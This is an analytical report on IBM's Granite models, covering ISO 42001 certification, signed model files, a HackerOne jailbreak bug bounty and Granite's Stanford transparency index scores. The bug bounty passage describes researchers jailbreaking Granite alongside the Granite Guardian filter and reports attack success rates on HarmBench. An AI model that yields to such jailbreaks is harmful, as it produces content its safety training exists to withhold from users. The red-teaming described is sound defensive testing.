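IBM obtained its certificate in 2025 from Schellman, a US certification body. The process took less than three months, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. The certificate applies to the management system for Granite's language models, and its scope does not mention the speech, vision and forecasting models. IBM gives the certificate number as 1102257-1, and anyone can look up certificates by number in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*.

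IBM has described its ISO 42001 result in two ways. Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, reported "zero non-conformities". In a later IBM post, *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist reported "zero major non-conformities", which leaves room for minor ones. The later wording is safer to rely on, but it is a modest claim, since no organisation can get the certificate with a major non-conformity still open.

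IBM says that an outside auditor has had direct access to Granite's training data, but it does not explain in its announcement of the certificate what Schellman's staff examined. Gauthier and Leist say that the audit covered governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards, and that IBM's data system held more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. No audit team could read that much in three months, so any review of the data itself must have relied on sampling or automated checks. The audit is evidence that IBM has a working clearance process, but it cannot show that every document that passed through it was lawful to use.

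IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* correctly applies the ISO 42001 certification to the company's management system, but press reports have often applied it to the models. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, wrote that the Granite 4.0 models "are ISO 42001 certified". IBM encouraged this reading when its vice-president for AI models, David Cox, called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". IBM released Granite 4.1 and 4.2 after the audit, and it can develop new models under the same certificate without Schellman testing any of them for accuracy or safety. A hospital that wants to know how often Granite 4.2 misreads a prescription has to test that itself.

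IBM's claim to be first holds only if it is limited to developers of open models, because the AI Governance Handbook dates Anthropic's certification to January 2025, before IBM's. The announcement's headline calls IBM the first "major" open-source developer to be certified, but its opening sentence drops "major". Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, said only that IBM was "one of the first" open-source providers. The announcement also wrongly describes Granite as having been under Apache 2.0 "from the beginning", when the launch models were proprietary. IBM was certainly early, but being first would not make its process better than that of a company certified a year later.

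### Signed files and the bug bounty

IBM also signs its model files cryptographically, so users can check that they have the files IBM released, even if they downloaded them from another company's website. The signing software computes a hash of the files and uses a secret key to create a signature for it. The user's software then recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. The check fails if even one number in the weights has changed.

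IBM was already signing the Granite 4.0 language models in October 2025, as Crouse reported. By 29 April 2026 it was also signing the vision, speech, embedding and guardian models it released, although it still describes the feature as experimental. A valid signature is not evidence of what is in the training data or how good the answers are, because IBM could sign a bad model. It also doesn't extend the indemnity to free downloads. A firm that fine-tunes Granite changes the weights, so IBM's signature will no longer match and the firm will have to sign its own version.

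The bug bounty tests how the models behave under attack. IBM offers rewards through the security company HackerOne to researchers who can "jailbreak" Granite, that is, get it to produce output that its safety training should prevent. The $100,000 limit covers all the rewards together, though Crouse's phrase "payouts of up to $100,000" could be read as the limit for a single flaw. HackerOne invites the participants, and IBM uses the successful attacks to generate new safety-training data.

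The researchers attack Granite together with Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. IBM reports that with Guardian in place, 0.03% of attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The bounty is a harder test because people can adapt their attacks to the responses they get. Neither result applies to a firm that downloads a Granite language model and runs it without Guardian.

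## How Stanford's transparency index scored Granite in 2024 and 2025

Granite scored 64 out of 100 in the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and 95 in the December 2025 edition, the highest score in the index's history. The index measures how much a developer discloses about its model, not whether the model is good or the developer's practices are sound. Its rules do not require anyone to check a company's figures against one another.

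### How the index works

The index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other AI products. Its 100 indicators are yes-or-no questions worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover how the model is made, including its data, computing and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, risks and release, and 36 cover its use, including customers, security reports and rules for users. A company therefore gets as much credit for an organisation chart of the model team as for a list of the outside training data and where to get it.

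For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13, including IBM, wrote their own reports answering each indicator. They had four weeks, or up to six on request. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the Stanford team wrote the reports from company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, using an AI agent to help with the search. The ten unscored companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part or did not reply.

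Two team members scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers to about 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points.

A company can earn a point by disclosing that it does not do something. In its 2025 report, which Stanford CRFM published with the scores, IBM said that it uses no mechanism for detecting text generated by Granite and does not work with governments on testing its models after release. It earned a point for each answer. IBM also said that it gives early access to Granite to two leaderboards, which rank models by their test results, and that it can keep the results off the leaderboard after seeing them. This lets IBM hide a poor result, but describing the arrangement helped it earn another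 point.

Stanford also gave IBM a point for stating its safety threshold, without judging whether that threshold is safe enough. IBM says it holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of prompts its own researchers published to test whether a model gives harmful answers. Granite 3.0 8B averaged about 0.85, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on the seven kinds of harm IBM tests. Stanford gave another point for an answer in which IBM reports an AttaQ score of 8.15, which is impossible on that scale, and does not name the model. If IBM meant 0.815, that model passed by only 0.015.

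### 64 points in May 2024

IBM first appeared in the index's second edition, version 1.1. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) covers Granite 13B, the launch model that customers used through watsonx. IBM earned 22 of 32 points for transparency about how the model was built, 22 of 33 for the model itself and 20 of 35 for its use. Its total was 64, compared with an average of 58 and a top score of 85.

IBM earned all seven points for computing. For example, it disclosed that it trained the model on 256 processors in its data centre in Washington, D.C., and that training version 1 used about 153 MWh of electricity and produced 22 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

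One of those seven points appears to rest on a mistake. The indicator required the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and the scorers accepted "240TFLOPs", or 240 trillion operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 13 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens would require about 2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 800 million times the accepted figure. IBM had reported 120 teraflops for each of two training periods, which was probably the speed of each processor in trillions of operations per second. At that speed, the 256 processors IBM reported would carry out about 2.4 × 10²³ operations in the stated 2,208 hours, close to the estimate.

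The scorers did not give IBM the point for disclosing the copyright status of its training data. IBM had pointed to its copyright filtering, but they found the presence or absence of copyrighted data "unclear in spite of information on copyright filtering". They withheld the points for licences and personal information for similar reasons. They gave IBM a separate point for reducing copyrighted material, although the only measure they noted was a statement that US copyright had expired on the Project Gutenberg books.

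None of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition covers the copyright status of the training data. IBM failed the indicator on this in 2024, and its 2025 score of 95 does not show that it has since disclosed the information.

### 95 points in December 2025

The third edition scored Granite 3.3, which IBM released with open weights in April 2025. The average score fell 17 points to 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the nine companies Stanford scored in both editions, the only ones to improve were IBM and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses.

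| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Stanford team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Stanford team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
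| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Stanford team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Stanford team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Stanford team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Stanford team |

IBM earned all 34 points on how it built the model, 28 of 30 on the model itself and 33 of 36 on its use. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points on how they built their models.

IBM earned six points that no other company did. Wan and colleagues identify three of them in their text: IBM named its sources of licensed data, released code for training and running the model, and published a risk evaluation that outsiders can repeat. Their scores for each group of indicators imply that the other three concern the training data. IBM met four training-data indicators that almost no other company met: the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, outside access to the data, and enough detail for others to replicate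 it. Writer also met one of these four, but the group scores do not show which.

Some of these points are easier to earn than their names suggest. The code a company releases need not match the code it used internally. To earn the replicability point, a company must list the public datasets and those available from third parties, but it need not disclose anything about data it made itself. IBM earned the point for outside access by naming Schellman, its ISO 42001 auditor.

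IBM missed five points. It lost one because it had not measured how much Granite's training data overlapped with the tests it used to report the model's abilities. A model that has already seen a test's questions can score well by remembering the answers, so IBM's benchmark results are less reliable without this measurement. IBM promised to publish it for Granite 4. The company lost the other four points because it had no repeatable evaluation of its safety training, gave no breakdown of use by country, did not name its five largest business customers, and did not publish how often it enforced its rules for users. No company earned the points for test overlap or for a repeatable evaluation of safety training.

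IBM gave the same answer to two questions about safety training but earned a point for only one. The first asked for risk scores from before and after the training, and the second asked for the code and prompts needed to repeat the comparison. IBM replied that it had no "before" scores because the model could not follow instructions before the training and was unsuitable for the tests. The scorers accepted this explanation for the first question but not for the second, where the rules exempt only companies that do nothing to reduce risk. Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclose how well their safety measures work, although IBM had said that it did not make the comparison.

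### Checking the energy and duration figures

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy, water and total computing used for their models. IBM's figures are detailed enough for a reader to recalculate, but they are for Granite 3.0 8B, not the 3.3 model that Stanford scored.

Stanford CRFM records 832,102 GPU-hours for training Granite 3.0 8B, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. IBM assumes that each processor draws 0.7 kilowatts, and multiplies by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overheads:

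832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kWh, or 757 MWh

For carbon, IBM uses the US average of 0.39 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh:

757,000 kWh × 0.39 kg per kWh ≈ 295,000 kg, or 295 tonnes

The arithmetic is right, but the result is an estimate based on an assumed power draw and a national average carbon rate. The choice of rate matters a good deal, since IBM's 2024 figures for Granite 13B imply only about 0.145 kg per kWh. Between the two models, reported energy use rose about fivefold and reported emissions about thirteenfold, and the higher carbon rate accounts for the rest of the increase in emissions.

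IBM estimated water use the same way, multiplying the energy by 2.83 litres per kWh, a rate it measured at its data centre in April 2025. That gives 2.1 million litres.

These figures cover only the final training run. IBM reported 7.7 million GPU-hours for developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, and the final run of the 8B model accounted for about 11%. The same method gives an estimate of about 7,000 MWh and 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the whole effort.

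IBM put the cost of the 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final run and later training. It used a market price of $2.25 per GPU-hour. The final run comes to $1.9 million at that price, which matches IBM's rounded figure of $2 million. The total appears to leave out salaries and fees for licensed data.

The stated duration does not fit the other figures well. IBM said that it trained the model on 768 processors over 120 days, which would come to about 2.2 million GPU-hours if all of them ran continuously. But 832,102 GPU-hours is only about 45 days of continuous running on 768 processors.

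IBM does not explain the gap. Processors may have stood idle while staff fixed faults or tested early versions. IBM may also have used fewer than 768 processors for much of the time, since an average of 289 would fit the GPU-hour total. Or the 120 days may include work that IBM left out of the GPU-hours. The GPU-hour total looks plausible, because multiplying it by the speed IBM measured gives 5.66 × 10²³ operations, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ given by the rule of six operations per parameter per token for 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens.

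The gap could affect the energy estimate, because idle processors still draw power. At full power for 120 days, the 768 processors would have used about 2,000 MWh, so the true figure could be above 757 MWh. Stanford's scorers recorded "120 days; 832k Nvidia H100 GPU hours" and awarded the point. The indicator requires both numbers to one significant figure, and a company can earn the point without showing that they are consistent with the number of processors.

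### Objections to the score

IBM scored 64 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, but the scores are not directly comparable because Stanford rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 were unchanged. Wan and colleagues say they made several indicators stricter, and seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points. IBM probably became more open, since it gained points while most others lost them, and it had switched from a proprietary model to open weights. But some requirements also became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind, and Stanford supplied a sample answer for every indicator. Wan and colleagues note almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples.

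The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies' ability to disclose information that outsiders could not have found, and suggest that more secretive companies are also less willing to write a report. They also checked six indicators that depend on public material, such as open weights and a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 on these and the others 3.5, so at least part of the overall gap probably reflects a real difference in openness. Self-reporting does not explain IBM's lead over the other six self-reporting companies, which averaged 47.

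A more serious objection is that IBM earned at least nine points for answering that a question did not apply or that it could not supply the information. Two were for its "not applicable" answers about the people who write training data. Three more were for questions about which distribution channels give IBM usage data, how much people use Granite and what they use it for. IBM answered that it had no usage data from any channel. Wan and colleagues changed the rules, partly in response to talks with companies, so that a developer would not lose points for information that only someone else holds.

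That is fair for free downloads, since IBM cannot see what people do with Granite on their own computers. It is less convincing for watsonx.ai, which IBM runs. IBM said that under its terms it cannot access usage data there, but in the same report it said most watsonx.ai use was in the United States and ranked watsonx.ai among its top channels by tokens consumed, so it evidently has some usage figures. Stanford did not always accept this excuse. It withheld the point for naming the largest business customers because IBM could have ranked them by revenue. Without the nine points, IBM would still have 86, 14 more than Writer.

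The four business-focused companies in the index averaged 68, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Holding less consumer data may also make it easier for them to be open about users, but it cannot be the main reason for the gap, which was widest for the making of the model. There, business-focused companies earned about five times as many points. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand this information because they take on some of the model's risks. Serving businesses does not guarantee openness, however. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, and one company refused to take part, saying such transparency was inappropriate for firms serving businesses.

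The Stanford centre that houses the index, and the institute it belongs to, have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores. Google scored 41, so a partnership does not seem to guarantee a high score. Anyone can read IBM's answers alongside the scorers' reasons.

Stanford's index ranked IBM first among the companies it scored, but it excludes non-profit and academic developers, some of which release all their training data. The ranking therefore does not show that Granite is the most transparent language model.

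The problem of outdated figures is harder to dismiss. IBM's energy, cost and risk figures describe Granite 3.0, and its speed test used 3.1. In IBM's numbering, a minor version can be an earlier model with further training, so the 3.0 figures may cover most of the work behind 3.3 but omit what IBM did later. Under Stanford's rule, the computing total should cover all stages of the final model's training.

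The score is also out of date for anyone choosing a current Granite model. IBM earned the replicability point by listing the outside datasets behind Granite 3.0, but starting with Granite 4.1 it stopped naming most of its sources. Based on the documentation Kili Technology found in September 2026, Granite 4.2 would probably not earn that point unless IBM gave Stanford the missing list.
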